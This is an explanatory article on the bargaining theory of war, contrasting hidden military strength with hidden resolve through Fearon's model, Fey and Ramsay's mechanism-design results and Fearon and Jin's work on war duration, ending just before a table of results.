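# Uncertainty over military capabilities versus uncertainty over resolve

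## What do capability and resolve mean in the bargaining theory of war?

In international relations, the bargaining theory of war explains war as the failure of two states to reach a deal that both would have preferred to fighting. Fighting destroys lives and money, so both sides would have done better to agree beforehand on whatever division of territory or influence the war finally produces. Governments can foresee this, yet wars still occur. Earlier scholars mostly looked for a motive, such as land, status or a ruler's ambition, and considered a war explained once they had found one. Lake and Wan (2025), in *Paradigm Shift*, describe how the bargaining view displaced this approach from the mid-1990s and became standard in widely used textbooks.

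The political scientist James Fearon gave the theory its usual form in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Part of his explanation for war is that each government knows things its rival does not and has reasons to lie about them. This private information is of two kinds. Capability, or strength, covers whatever affects a state's chance of winning. Resolve is a state's willingness to fight, meaning how much it will suffer for what is at stake. A country may have a better army, or care more about a border province, than its neighbours realise. Misjudging either capability or resolve can lead to war, but the two affect the bargaining calculation in different ways.

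### The bargaining range

Fearon's model has two states, A and B, in dispute over something they can divide, such as a stretch of territory, whose total value is 1. A settlement gives A a share x and leaves B with 1 − x. Either state can go to war instead, in which case A wins everything with probability p and B wins everything otherwise. Win or lose, A pays a cost cA and B pays a cost cB. The expected value of war is therefore p − cA for A and 1 − p − cB for B.

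A prefers any share larger than p − cA to fighting. B prefers a settlement to fighting if 1 − x is larger than 1 − p − cB, or equivalently if x is smaller than p + cB. Both sides therefore prefer any settlement between p − cA and p + cB to war. The width of this bargaining range is cA + cB, the total cost of war (C), so the range exists if fighting costs anything.

Fearon illustrates this with two players who have 100 dollars to split. They can instead fight, which costs each player 20 dollars and gives each a 50 percent chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = 30 dollars to each, so neither should accept less than 30. Every whole-dollar split from 31–69 to 69–31 leaves both better off than a fight.

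The result depends on three debatable assumptions. First, leaders must not be risk-seeking, meaning they must like a sure half of the prize at least as much as a coin toss for all or nothing. Fearon thinks nearly all leaders meet this condition, with Hitler a possible exception. Second, the prize must be divisible, which a throne, for example, is not. Fearon doubts that indivisibility explains many wars, because states can add side payments, link one issue to another or even draw lots, as Mafia families have reportedly done with construction contracts. Powell (2006) went further and argued that wars over indivisible prizes actually result from the inability to make binding promises. Third, each state must act as a single decision-maker that bears the costs of war, so the model excludes rulers who collect the gains while soldiers and taxpayers bear them.

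### Where strength and resolve enter

If A acquires a weapon in the 100-dollar game that raises its chance of winning from 50 to 70 percent, the value of war rises from 30 to 50 dollars for A and falls from 30 to 10 dollars for B, whether or not B knows about the weapon. The range of A's possible shares in a peaceful deal shifts from 30–70 dollars to 50–90 dollars, but its width stays the same.

Suppose instead that the armies stay the same but A becomes more willing to bear losses, so that war costs it 5 dollars rather than 20. War is now worth 45 dollars to A and still worth 30 to B. Only A's end of the range has moved, from 30 to 45, and the range has narrowed because the total cost of war has fallen.

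The cost in these calculations is the damage of war relative to the value of the prize, so a single number can represent resolve. Suppose A values the prize at v and expects a war to do it k worth of damage. Fighting is worth pv − k to A, and a share x of the prize is worth xv. A prefers the settlement when xv > pv − k, or, dividing by v, when x > p − k/v. The ratio k/v is cA. If A expects damage of 20, its relative cost is 0.2 when it values the prize at 100 and 0.05 when it values the prize at 400. A rival who cannot tell which value A holds is therefore in the same position as one who knows the value is 100 but cannot tell whether the damage would be 20 or 5. Fey and Ramsay (2011), in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*, use this equivalence to treat an unknown value of the prize as an unknown cost. It also means that a state with little to gain has low resolve even if it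 expects a war to do it little harm.

Fey and Ramsay give a historical example of each kind of uncertainty. In the 1930s the British Foreign Office was uncertain about Germany's resolve. It had a fairly good picture of German armaments but did not know how far Hitler would go for territory. Before the 1973 war, Egypt and Syria were uncertain about Israel's strength. They had little doubt that Israel would fight if attacked, but they did not know how well its army would cope with a surprise attack on two fronts.

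### Why ignorance is not enough

The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that wars usually begin when two nations disagree about their relative strength. In the 100-dollar game, if both players are certain of winning, each values a fight at 80 dollars, and no split of 100 gives both of them 80. If each instead puts their chances at 60 percent, each wants at least 40 dollars, and many splits satisfy both. Because fighting costs each player 20 dollars, their estimates must add up to more than 140 percent before no acceptable split remains.

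Fearon asks how rational governments could come to hold such estimates. On the standard definition of rationality, which goes back to the economist John Harsanyi, two people with the same information should reach the same probability. Disagreement among analysts who study identical evidence may well be common because war is complicated, but it reflects the limits of human reasoning, which is a different explanation. Rational governments can disagree about their chances only if they hold different information about their weapons, their war plans or what third countries will do. Each should then realise that its own estimate is missing something. If the two pooled what they knew, they would arrive at one estimate and see the range of deals.

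War can also happen when the two sides agree completely about strength. Fearon shows this with a simple game in which A seizes a share of the prize and B either acquiesces or fights. If A knows B's cost, it takes exactly p + cB, the most that B will tolerate, and there is no war. Now suppose that in the 100-dollar game, with even odds and a cost to A of 20, A doesn't know which of two types B is. The resolute type has a cost of 10 and will fight unless it keeps 40 dollars. The irresolute type has a cost of 30 and will fight only if it keeps less than 20. A can safely take 60, or it can take 80 and risk war with the resolute type. If A thinks there is a 70 percent chance that B is irresolute, taking 80 yields on average 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 30 = 65 dollars, which is more than the safe 60. So a rational A accepts a 30 percent chance of war. If A's own cost were 40, the gamble would average 59 dollars,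 and A would take the safe 60.

In Fearon's general version B's cost can take any value in a range. Let H(z) be the probability that B's cost is below z. If A demands x, B fights when its cost is below x − p, so A can expect

(1 − H(x − p)) · x + H(x − p) · (p − cA).

If A demands slightly more, it gains slightly more if B gives way, but if the increase makes B fight, A loses the difference between x and p − cA. A's best demand balances the possible gain against the risk of war. When every cost for B between 0 and some maximum m is equally likely, and A's best demand falls short of the whole prize, the chance of war is (1 − cA/m)/2. With cA at 0.2 and m at 0.4, it is 25 percent, and it falls to zero only when cA is at least as high as m. Sechser describes the same trade-off in *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion* for any state that makes threats. Such a state wants the largest concession it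 can get and also wants to avoid war, but larger demands make war more likely.

### Why a state cannot simply ask

B cannot prevent this kind of war just by telling A its cost of fighting. If A took 60 dollars instead of 80 from any state that claimed to be resolute, both types would make the claim, since both would rather keep 40 dollars than 20, and A would learn nothing from it. Economists call such statements, which cost nothing to make, cheap talk. Fearon proved that when B's cost of war is hidden, A makes the same demand whatever B announces, as long as A does not choose at random among demands. The risk of war is then the same as if B had said nothing.

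War by this route therefore requires both private information and an incentive to misrepresent it, meaning that a state can expect to gain from exaggerating or hiding the truth. With private information alone, the two governments could reach a settlement by talking.

A state may have an incentive to exaggerate its strength or resolve to win concessions or deter a challenge, but it may also have an incentive to hide them. The clearest case is war plans, an example Lake and Wan use. Showing a convincing plan might persuade the weaker side to give in, but it would destroy the advantage that made the plan convincing. A government may also hide its willingness to fight so that it doesn't look like the aggressor. Fearon was more tentative about concealed strength than about exaggerated resolve, and wrote in 1995 that nobody had yet worked out the theory behind concealing strength.

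What a state wants its rival to believe also depends on who makes the final offer. In the model in *Bargaining and War* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2013), a rich country offers a poor country that is ready to attack just enough to make attacking unattractive. The rich country's own cost of war has no effect on the payment. The poor country therefore gains by persuading the rich country that its own cost of war is low, but not by stressing how terrible war would be for the rich country. If the poor country made a take-it-or-leave-it demand instead, the rich country's fear of war would matter a great deal.

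A government's statements are more informative when it backs them with a costly signal, an action such as mobilising troops that a weaker or less resolved state would not find worth imitating. Some risk of war usually remains even then, and Fearon notes that such signals can increase it. Commitment problems are a separate cause of war that does not require private information. They arise when both sides can see a deal that would be good for them but cannot trust each other to keep it.

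### A private taste and a used car

Economists who study auctions and markets have a more general way to describe the difference between hidden resolve and hidden strength, which is to distinguish independent values from interdependent values. Values are independent when what something is worth to one person does not depend on what it is worth to others. *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2020* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2020) gives the example of a charity auction for dinner with a celebrity. If a rival turns out to adore the celebrity, the first bidder will have to pay more to win but would enjoy the dinner just as much. In Akerlof's *The Market for Lemons* (1970), the seller of a used car knows whether it is a good one and the buyer cannot tell. The values here are interdependent because what the seller knows bears directly on what the car is worth to the buyer, so a buyer who finds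 the seller eager to sell has reason to reconsider the price.

If B learns that A is resolved, in the sense that it would suffer little from a war, B knows that A will be harder to buy off, but B's own prospects on the battlefield do not change. A state's strength affects its rival's prospects too. If A turns down a generous offer because it knows its army is better than anyone supposes, then B's prospects in a war were worse than B believed. When strength is uncertain, an offer or a refusal can therefore change what a state expects from its own war, as well as what it expects its rival to accept.

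*Learning When to Fight* (Gibilisco, Hirsch and Minowa, 2026) puts both cases into one model. One state has a hidden quantity s, and a parameter λ between 0 and 1 sets how much s affects its chance of winning and how much it affects its cost of war. Its chance of winning is a known baseline plus λs, and its cost is a known baseline minus (1 − λ)s. Its own payoff from war therefore rises by exactly s whatever the value of λ, so it has the same reason to fight in both cases. The cases differ only in the opponent's payoff, which falls by λs. That is zero when s affects only cost (λ = 0) and the full s when it affects only strength (λ = 1).

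Gibilisco and colleagues also drop the usual assumption that a state knows its own strength from the start. In their model, a state must spend resources to learn its strength, as real states do through secret exercises and weapons tests, and its opponent cannot see whether it has done so. Fey and Ramsay compared the two kinds of uncertainty in Fearon's simpler setting, where each side knows its own characteristics but is uncertain about the other's. They found that when strength is hidden and the losses from war are small enough, no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace.

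## Why is hidden strength harder to bargain around than hidden costs?

Most results about crisis bargaining hold only for the sequence of moves the theorist chose, and small changes to that sequence can overturn them. In the standard model of alternating offers, for example, a country cannot go to war in a round in which it made the proposal. Theorists who lifted this restriction found peaceful outcomes that the original model did not have. A model of a parliament can copy its fixed rules about who proposes and who votes, but a crisis has no such rules. Either government can make proposals, bring in a mediator or attack while talks are still going on.

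Fey and Ramsay therefore looked for conclusions that would hold whatever the rules of bargaining were. They used mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies which outcomes any set of rules could produce. In 1990, Banks's *Equilibrium Behavior in Crisis Bargaining Games* had applied it to crises where only one side has private information. Banks found that the more the informed side can expect from war, the better the settlements it gets and the more likely it is to fight. Fey and Ramsay studied the case where both sides have private information.

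### How one proof can cover every negotiation

Their main tool is the revelation principle, which the economist Roger Myerson published in 1979. Suppose each government writes down its whole plan for a crisis, including what it would demand if its costs were low and when it would give in if they were high. It gives the plan to an envoy and privately reports its type, meaning whether its costs are low or high, and the envoy carries out the matching part. The outcome is the same as if the governments had negotiated for themselves. A government that lied to its envoy would only get what it could have got by acting like a different type in the original negotiation. So if the plans were in equilibrium, meaning that no type could gain by changing its behaviour, no type can gain by lying to the envoy. Every equilibrium of every negotiation therefore has the same outcomes as some simple scheme in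 which both sides report their types and neither can gain by lying.

Fey and Ramsay illustrate this with a simple crisis game. State A can challenge the status quo. If it does, state B gives in or resists, and if B resists, A backs down or fights. Each state's cost of war is either low or high. For suitable values of these costs, there is an equilibrium in which A always challenges, B resists only if its cost is low, and A fights a resisting B only if its own cost is low. The matching scheme assigns an outcome to each of the four possible pairs of reports. If B reports a high cost, it gives in, whatever A reports. If B reports a low cost, A backs down after reporting a high cost and goes to war after reporting a low one. If A has a low cost but reports a high one, the lie makes no difference when B gives in. When B resists, A gets nothing instead of the p − cA it could expect from war. A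 low-cost A therefore reports honestly as long as its cost is below p.

Nobody can examine every conceivable negotiation, but the honest reporting schemes all have the same simple mathematical form. Proving that none of them always ends in peace would prove that no negotiation does.

Because states have no court above them to enforce agreements, Fey and Ramsay add the condition that agreements must be voluntary. Each state must always have some action available that leads either to war or to a settlement at least as good for it as war. It can take that action after seeing the terms, whereas economists who study contracts usually let people bind themselves before they learn the final terms. A state can also learn from the terms, since a generous offer may show that the other side is weak. It therefore compares a settlement with the war it expects after seeing the offer.

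### Hidden costs: one split that suits every type

Suppose both governments know the probability p that A would win a war, and each is unsure only about the other's cost of fighting. An arbitrator could propose giving A a share p of what they dispute and B the remaining 1 − p. Each does better by accepting than by fighting, as long as war costs it anything. Neither can improve its share by bluffing, because the proposal doesn't depend on what they say. So when only costs are hidden, some procedure can always keep the peace.

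The parties may still not use that procedure. In the 100-dollar game where B's cost was either 10 or 30 dollars, a 50–50 split would have left both states better off than fighting, whichever cost B had. But A could make the demand, and it did better on average by demanding 80 dollars and risking war. So peace in this game depends on rules that stop A from setting the terms.

A procedure that always keeps the peace also gives resolute states little reward for their resolve. If war never happens, a state's cost of fighting never affects what it receives. Any type that expected a smaller settlement than another would copy the other's behaviour, so all types must expect the same settlement.

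If costs can be as low as zero, a type of A that loses nothing by fighting will not accept less than p. Since all types of A expect the same share, every type must expect at least p. By the same argument, every type of B must expect at least 1 − p. These two amounts add up to the whole prize, so A expects exactly p and B exactly 1 − p, whatever their resolve. If even the most resolute type would lose something in a war, a range of peaceful splits around p is possible, but all types of a state still expect the same share.

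Fey and Ramsay conclude that a state can profit from its resolve only in a crisis with some risk of war. So if governments with more resolve regularly get better terms in actual diplomacy, those negotiations must carry some risk of war.

The result also holds when leaders face audience costs, the political penalties they suffer at home for their conduct in a crisis. *Domestic Constraints in Crisis Bargaining* (2021) shows that, however these costs work, any procedure that always keeps the peace still gives a leader the same payoff regardless of the leader's private information.

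### Hidden strength: every type wants the strong state's terms

Now suppose the governments know each other's costs, but each knows the quality of only its own army. The stakes are again 100 dollars, and war costs each side 10 dollars. Each army is equally likely to be strong or weak. Two armies of the same quality have even odds, and a strong army beats a weak one 80 percent of the time. Both governments know all these numbers.

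If an arbitrator knew the odds, it could again divide the prize to match them, 50–50 between equals and 80–20 in favour of a strong state facing a weak one. Both sides would be better off than in a war. But the arbitrator has to ask the states how strong they are. An honest strong state would get 80 dollars half the time and 50 the other half, or 65 on average, while an honest weak one would average 35. A weak state that claimed to be strong would also average 65, and because the settlement prevents the war, the claim would never be tested.

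As with hidden costs, a procedure that always keeps the peace must therefore give a strong state and a weak one the same amount on average. The strong state can always fight instead, so that amount must be at least what it expects from war. It would face a weak army half the time and a strong one half the time, so its chance of winning is 65 percent and war is worth 55 dollars to it. Every type of A must then expect at least 55 dollars, and so must every type of B. That adds up to 110 dollars, but there are only 100 to divide, so no procedure can guarantee peace.

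If war instead costs each side 15 dollars, fighting is worth only 50 dollars to a strong state, so everyone would accept an even split. In this example, peace can be guaranteed when the two sides' costs add up to at least 30 dollars.

Fey and Ramsay's general proof follows the same steps. Let PA be the chance of winning that the strongest possible A expects, averaged over all the types that B might be, and let PB be the same for the strongest possible B. Let UA and UB be the average settlements under a procedure that always keeps the peace. Each is the same for every type of that state, because any difference would lead one type to imitate another. The strongest types will not accept less than they expect from war, so

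UA ≥ PA − cA and UB ≥ PB − cB.

The settlements divide one prize, so UA + UB = 1. Adding the two conditions gives

cA + cB ≥ PA + PB − 1.

The right-hand side is the cost threshold. If the total cost of war is below it, no procedure with voluntary agreements can guarantee peace. This holds even if states learn during the talks. An offer may raise or lower a strong state's estimate of its chances, but its revised estimates average out to PA over all the offers it might receive, so learning doesn't change the sum.

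The same steps show why hidden costs are easier to handle. When only costs are hidden, both states use the same p, and the most demanding types want at most p and 1 − p, which add up to 1. When strength is hidden, the strongest A knows that B may be weaker than the strongest B but can't be stronger. The strongest B reasons the same way about A, so their estimated chances of winning add up to more than 1. In the example, two strong states each reasonably expect to win 65 percent of the time, although the true odds are even, because neither can see that the other is strong too.

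If the total cost is at or above the threshold, a single fixed split is enough. A receives PA − cA whatever its strength, which is as much as its strongest type could expect from fighting, and B receives the rest, which is at least PB − cB. The split doesn't depend on what the states privately know, so a weak state does as well as a strong one. As with resolve, states can gain from hidden strength only if there is some risk of war. Fey and Ramsay use this to simplify a proof in a 1998 model by the political scientist Alastair Smith, in which a leader announces that the country will defend a smaller ally and voters later decide whether to keep the leader. Smith needed several steps to prove that the announcement can reveal information only if war is possible. The result follows almost at once because every type must expect the same payoff in a crisis with no risk of war.

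If the total cost of war is below the threshold, an outsider could make up the difference with a subsidy, which would have to be at least 10 dollars in the example where war costs each side 10 dollars. When war costs little and the strongest types are nearly certain of winning, the subsidy needed can approach the value of the whole prize. Peace is also possible without a subsidy if the total cost is as large as the prize, but Fey and Ramsay think real wars rarely cost that much relative to what is at stake.

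*Mechanism design goes to war* (Fey and Ramsay 2009) proves that it does not help for a mediator to discourage false claims by withholding part of the prize from any state that says it is strong. All types must still expect the same average settlement, and the strongest will still fight rather than take less than war would bring them. Withholding part of the prize only widens the gap between what the states require and what is available.

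### One unknown army

In William Reed's 2003 model, which Fey and Ramsay use as an example, only B has private information. A makes a single take-it-or-leave-it demand. B knows the probability p that A would win a war, while A knows only the range in which p lies. Suppose p is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.3 and 0.7, so the spread d, the width of this range, is 0.4. The strongest possible B has a 70 percent chance of winning, while A expects to win half the time. The threshold is 0.7 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.2, or half the spread.

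Suppose war costs each side 0.05. The strongest B will not settle for less than 0.65. Ruling out war requires giving every B at least that much, which leaves at most 0.35 for A. But A can expect 0.5 − 0.05 = 0.45 from fighting. The two demands add up to 1.1, so no procedure can satisfy both unless an outsider adds 0.1.

If war costs each side 0.15, for a total of 0.3, the strongest B will settle for 0.55 and A will settle for 0.35. Any fixed split that gives A between 0.35 and 0.45 keeps the peace. In Reed's model, however, A sets the terms, and its best demand is 0.55. B then fights if p is below 0.4, which happens a quarter of the time. In those wars A's chance of winning averages 35 percent, so they are worth 0.35 − 0.15 = 0.2 to it. Overall A can expect

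0.75 × 0.55 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.4625.

The most A could demand without risking war is 0.45. A accepts a 25 percent chance of war to gain little more than 1 percent of the prize. A's best demand carries no risk of war only when the total cost of war reaches 0.4, the whole spread. When the total cost is between 0.2 and 0.4, some procedure would guarantee peace, but A does better by making a demand that risks war.

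In *Is an Ultimatum the Last Word on Crisis Bargaining?*, Fey and Kenkel (2019) studied crises in which one side has private information. They proved that, for a wide class of negotiations, every equilibrium has the same risk of war and the same division of benefits as some take-it-or-leave-it offer. If two types of B both settle, they must get the same terms, or the one with worse terms would copy the other. The types too strong for those terms fight. The same thing happens after an ultimatum, so a state free to choose how to bargain gains nothing from longer talks that it couldn't get from its best ultimatum. The proof covers hidden costs as well as hidden strength. Fey and Kenkel also found no significant relationship between issuing an ultimatum and going to war in historical crises, as they would expect if states choose among procedures that lead to the same result.

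Reed's model also shows that war does not require two overconfident governments. In the earlier case where the total cost is 0.1, A's best demand is 0.65, and B fights whenever p is below 0.6. If p is actually 0.55, B knows it has only a 45 percent chance of winning, while A thinks its own chance is 50 percent. Their estimates add up to 95 percent, so together they are slightly pessimistic. B still fights, because war is worth 0.40 to it and the settlement only 0.35. Wittman (2009), in *Bargaining in the Shadow of War*, studied the more general case where each side has some private information about how a war would turn out. He too found that wars are possible when both sides are jointly pessimistic. These results are a problem for Blainey's view that wars begin when rivals disagree about who is stronger, with both expecting to win.

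### How much war remains below the threshold

Bester and Wärneryd (2006), in *Conflict and the Social Contract*, had already proved a threshold of this kind for wars, lawsuits and other contests. In their model, a fight destroys part of the prize, and states can sign a contract that an outside authority enforces. Even with that enforcement, peace cannot be guaranteed below the threshold, so the lack of a world government cannot be the whole explanation.

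They also asked how low the chance of war can be when peace cannot be guaranteed. In their numerical example, each side's strength is 1, 2, 3 or 4, with equal probability. The chance of winning depends on both strengths, and a side of strength 4 beats one of strength 1 about 97 percent of the time. Some procedure can guarantee peace if war destroys at least 28.6 percent of the prize. As the share destroyed falls below that, the chance of war under the best procedure rises quickly.

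| Share of the prize that war destroys | Lowest possible chance of war |
|---|---|
| 27% | 11% |
| 25% | 21% |
| 20% | 41% |
| 15% | 53% |
| 10% | 83% |

Bester and Wärneryd also proved that as the cost of war falls toward zero, the chance of war approaches at least 1 minus the chance that both sides are of the weakest type. In this example, that is 15 in 16, or about 94 percent. These figures depend on the example, in which small differences in strength matter a great deal, and are not estimates for real crises.

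In the example, the best procedure needs some risk of war to discourage false claims of strength, but the strongest pairs do not always run the most risk. When war destroys 27 percent of the prize, unequal opponents always settle. Equal opponents sometimes fight, unless both are of the weakest type. The chance of war is 43 percent when both have strength 2 and 74 percent when both have strength 4. When war destroys 20 percent, two sides of strength 2 always fight, but a side of strength 2 and one of strength 4 fight only 35 percent of the time.

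Bester and Wärneryd also find that peace is harder to guarantee when both sides are probably weak. In the 100-dollar example with strong and weak armies, if each army has an 80 percent chance of being weak instead of 50, a strong state expects to win 74 percent of the time, and the threshold rises from 30 dollars to 48. If each army has only a 20 percent chance of being weak, a strong state expects to win 56 percent of the time, and the threshold falls to 12 dollars. A strong state is hardest to satisfy when strong states are rare, because it expects to meet a weak opponent. Bester and Wärneryd connect this to the Roman writer Vegetius, who advised anyone who wanted peace to prepare for war. However, their model starts after the states have armed, so it leaves out the cost of arming and how a rival would respond.

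Better information about the rival's army helps, at least when additional strength brings diminishing returns. In Reed's model, if A learned that p lies between 0.4 and 0.6 rather than between 0.3 and 0.7, the threshold would fall from 0.2 to 0.1.

### What the result depends on

Fey and Ramsay's theorem addresses whether peace can be guaranteed but does not estimate how often war happens. Just below the threshold, the unavoidable risk of war may be very small. Hidden costs can also produce a considerable risk when one side sets the terms, as in the 100-dollar game, where A accepted a 30 percent chance of war. Hidden strength therefore makes peace harder to guarantee, but it does not necessarily lead to war more often than hidden resolve does.

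The theorem also assumes that either state can start a war alone. In an earlier model, Fey and Ramsay assumed that war happens only if both sides choose it, and found no war in any equilibrium even though strength was hidden. A government that sees its rival is willing to fight can infer that the rival is probably strong, and so has reason to back out. Which assumption fits better depends on whether the weaker side can back out once the other has decided to attack. An invaded country can avoid a long war by giving in, as Fey and Ramsay note Denmark and Luxembourg did in 1940, but their condition that agreements be voluntary already allows for that.

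In the standard models, every crisis ends in a settlement or a war. In these models, a state with more to gain from war never does worse than a weaker type of the same state, and it generally runs a greater risk of fighting. Kenkel and Schram (2023), in *Uncertainty in Crisis Bargaining with Multiple Policy Options*, show that some of the standard conclusions change when states can also use sanctions, cyberattacks or limited strikes. In one of their examples, a weak defender gets 0.1 from war and 0.05 from a limited attack, while a strong one gets 0.2 from war and 0.3 from a limited attack, so the weak defender goes to war and the strong one does not. They compare this with Israel's response after it discovered in 2006 that Syria was building a nuclear reactor. Israel had a covert way to disable Syrian air defences, and it used this in a limited airstrike on the reactor instead of starting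 a wider war.

Fey and Ramsay also assume that the two governments have the same starting beliefs. Each knows which types the other might be, how likely each type is and how any two types would fare against each other. In the 100-dollar example, both know that a strong army beats a weak one 80 percent of the time. Two governments with different theories of how modern battles go might disagree about that number even if they knew everything about each other's forces, so the theorem does not apply to them.

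It also assumes that the two states' types are independent, so a state's own strength tells it nothing about its rival's. In their 2009 paper, Fey and Ramsay studied states whose prospects are linked, so a state that expects a lot from war can infer that its rival expects little. Each state's private information is its own value for war, and the two values can be any pair that adds up to less than 1. They again found that no procedure always keeps the peace when agreements are voluntary.

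The outcome changes if an outside power can hold the states to a procedure they accepted before knowing its terms. The outsider asks each state what war is worth to it. If the two answers add up to less than 1, each state gets the amount it named. If they add up to more, at least one state must have lied, and the outsider fines both by giving each the amount it named minus 1. Suppose war is worth 0.4 to A. An honest answer earns it 0.4. If it answers 0.5, it gets 0.5 with probability five in six and −0.5 with probability one in six, for an average of 0.33. A therefore does better by answering honestly, and there is never a war. The scheme works only because the outsider can collect the fine, since a state that could still choose war after hearing its terms would fight instead.

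## Why can hidden strength keep a war going?

Fey and Ramsay treat war as a single gamble that settles the dispute, so their theorem covers whether a war can break out but not how long it lasts. In most real wars, the two sides can keep bargaining while they fight. If they are fighting only because one of them knows something the other doesn't, a rapid exchange of offers should reveal it and end the war within days. Real wars last much longer. In the draft paper *Armed Conflict Bargaining*, Fearon and Jin (2021) put the median length since the Second World War at 3.4 months for wars between states and eight years for civil wars. They find that hidden strength can explain long wars but hidden costs cannot.

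### Bargaining while fighting

Their model is close to the one in Powell's *Bargaining and Learning While Fighting* (2004). A government and a rebel group, or two states, dispute revenue worth 1 a year. In each round the government offers the rebels a share. If they accept, the conflict ends and each side receives its share every year from then on. If they reject the offer, the two sides fight until the next round. If either side wins in that time, it gets all the revenue for good. Otherwise the government makes another offer. Fighting wastes part of the revenue, so the two sides together receive less than 1 a year while the war continues.

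The rebels are one of two types, and only they know which. One type demands more to stop fighting, either because it suffers less from fighting or because it is more likely to win. The government wants to concede only the least each type will accept, so it has reason to start with a low offer and raise it after each refusal. Economists call this screening, which means making offers that one type accepts and the other rejects to learn which type one faces.

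Fearon and Jin then shorten the time between offers to a week, a day and eventually almost nothing. If the war is still long, slow diplomacy cannot be the reason.

### Hidden costs: the war ends almost at once

In 1972 the economist Ronald Coase noticed that a seller can end up competing with his own later offers. If he asks a high price and plans to cut it when the buyer refuses, even an eager buyer will expect the cut and wait. When the seller can change the price again within the hour, the buyer loses almost nothing by waiting, so only the low price will sell. *Selling Consumer Data under Limited Commitment* (2025) summarises later proofs that, when offers are frequent enough, trade happens almost immediately and the seller earns no more than if every buyer were the least eager one. This result, called the Coase conjecture, requires that selling to the least eager buyer is still worthwhile.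 War meets the equivalent condition because the government has a bargaining range even with the most resolute rebels.

In Fearon and Jin's model, the government makes offers to rebels whose resolve it does not know. Irresolute rebels will fight for another week if they expect a better offer at the end of it. The government would gain if it could commit to keeping its offer unchanged for a year, but the rebels would not believe it. Once every irresolute group would have accepted, a further refusal must come from a resolute group, and the government would then rather improve its offer than keep fighting. Because the rebels foresee this, the government cannot use low offers to separate irresolute groups from resolute ones, and it soon offers terms that even resolute rebels accept.

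In the 100-dollar game where A gambled on demanding 80 dollars, B could only give in or fight a war to the end. If A could have made a milder demand the next morning, an irresolute B would have had a reason to hold out until then.

Fearon and Jin give a numerical example. While fighting, the government receives 0.3 a year, resolute rebels receive 0.5 and irresolute rebels 0.1. Each side has an even chance of winning, and a war without a settlement would last a year on average. The government starts out 75 percent sure that the rebels are irresolute, and both sides discount future income at 5 percent a year. If the government makes one offer a month, the wars that break out last less than two months on average and three months at most. With one offer a day, the longest possible war lasts three days. The rebels still refuse the first offer more than half the time, so frequent offers shorten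 these wars without making them rare.

Powell had reached the same conclusion using a model with different timing. He fixed the time between battles and let the government make as many offers as it liked during that time. When only costs are hidden and the government has time to make enough offers before the first battle, the two sides settle without fighting.

### Hidden strength: offers the government would regret

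Now suppose that the group with lower costs also has a slightly better army. If the war ends in a military victory, this strong group wins 51 percent of the time and the weak group 49 percent. With monthly offers, the average war now lasts 4.4 months and the longest nine. With daily offers, the average is still about three months and the longest about six and a half. When only costs are hidden, switching from monthly to daily offers cuts the longest war from three months to three days.

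The two examples differ in the government's own value for war. In the first, fighting to the end, spread over all future years, was worth about 0.49 a year to the government, whichever type it faced. It would therefore concede up to 0.51, and the resolute rebels wanted only 0.50. Conceding 0.50 was better than fighting even if the rebels were irresolute. In the second example, war against the weak group is worth 0.50 to the government, so it would concede at most 0.50 to that group, but the strong group wants 0.51. If the government offers 0.505 and the rebels accept, it learns that they are weak and that it would have done better to fight on. Economists call this ex post regret.

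The government makes such offers anyway because it has no better way to reach a deal with a strong group. It would like to stop at 0.50 and wait for the weak rebels to give in, but if every weak group accepted 0.50, any group that refused would have to be strong, and the government would immediately offer it 0.51. Weak rebels would then refuse 0.50 too. The government could jump straight to 0.51, but it prefers to fight as long as it thinks the rebels are probably weak. So it raises its offer in small steps, and at each step a weak group accepts with only a tiny probability. If acceptance were likely, the government would expect to be left with a bad bargain and would stop raising its offers so quickly. Both types almost always refuse, so the government learns very little from each refusal, and the war continues.

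This happens only if the government starts out fairly confident that the rebels are weak. Sjöström (2023), in *Long Wars*, a working paper on a similar model, calls this requirement the "lemons condition", meaning that the government would rather fight to the end than open with an offer that both types would accept. In the example, that offer concedes 0.51 and leaves the government with 0.49. Fighting to the end is worth 0.50 against weak rebels and 0.48 against strong ones, which averages 0.495 when the government is 75 percent sure that they are weak, so it fights. If it were less than 50 percent sure, it would do better to concede 0.51 at once, and the war would end as quickly as one over hidden costs. Bester and Wärneryd's result, that peace is harder to guarantee when both sides are probably weak, rests on similar reasoning.

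In the published version of *Long Wars*, Baliga and Sjöström (2026) use mechanism design, as Fey and Ramsay did, to prove that the expected length of such a war has a lower bound. A strong side insists on a large share, and its opponent grants that share only after the strong side has fought long enough to show its strength.

### How long the war can last

Fearon and Jin measure the problem with a ratio, here written q:

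q = (most the government would concede to weak rebels − least they would accept) / (least strong rebels would accept − least weak rebels would accept).

The numerator of q is the surplus from a deal with weak rebels, which is the width of the bargaining range with them. The denominator is the most the government can save by telling the two types apart. In the example with hidden costs, where the irresolute group is the weak one, q is (0.51 − 0.48)/(0.50 − 0.48) = 1.5. In the example with hidden strength, it is (0.50 − 0.47)/(0.51 − 0.47) = 0.75. When q is 1 or more, the government would rather give either type the more generous terms than fight it, so it never regrets a deal. When q is below 1, it regrets some deals.

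The ratio also determines how long the government spends making offers it would regret. Weak rebels can accept today's offer, or they can fight for another T years in the hope of getting the strong group's terms. Let r be the yearly discount rate and h the rate at which a war against weak rebels reaches a decisive end, so that h = 1 means such a war takes a year on average. The chance that the war is still undecided after T years is e^(−hT), and discounting reduces the value of the later settlement by a further factor of e^(−rT). An offer that leaves weak rebels indifferent between accepting and waiting must therefore lie a fraction e^(−(r + h)T) of the way from their own minimum to the strong group's minimum. The government starts to regret its offers when they pass a fraction q of the way. Setting the two fractions equal gives

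T = ln(1/q) / (r + h).

With q = 0.06, r = 0.05 and h = 1, T is 2.81/1.05, or about 2.7 years.

If surviving a battle reveals nothing about the rebels' strength, the offers take as long to reach the point of regret as they take to get from there to the strong group's terms. As offers become more frequent, the length of the longest possible war approaches 2T, which is about six and a half months for q = 0.75. This matches the result for daily offers.

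In many wars, though, survival is evidence of strength. Fearon and Jin give the example of a rural insurgency that has no hope of overthrowing the government. The government needs a year on average to crush a weak group and can never crush a strong one, so each month the rebels survive makes it more likely that they are strong. Pretending to be strong is also more dangerous for a weak group, because it may be crushed before it gets better terms. When offers are frequent, the war in this case lasts at most T.

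The table gives Fearon and Jin's results for several cases. The durations are for wars that break out, and the last column is the share of those wars that end in a settlement instead of a military victory.

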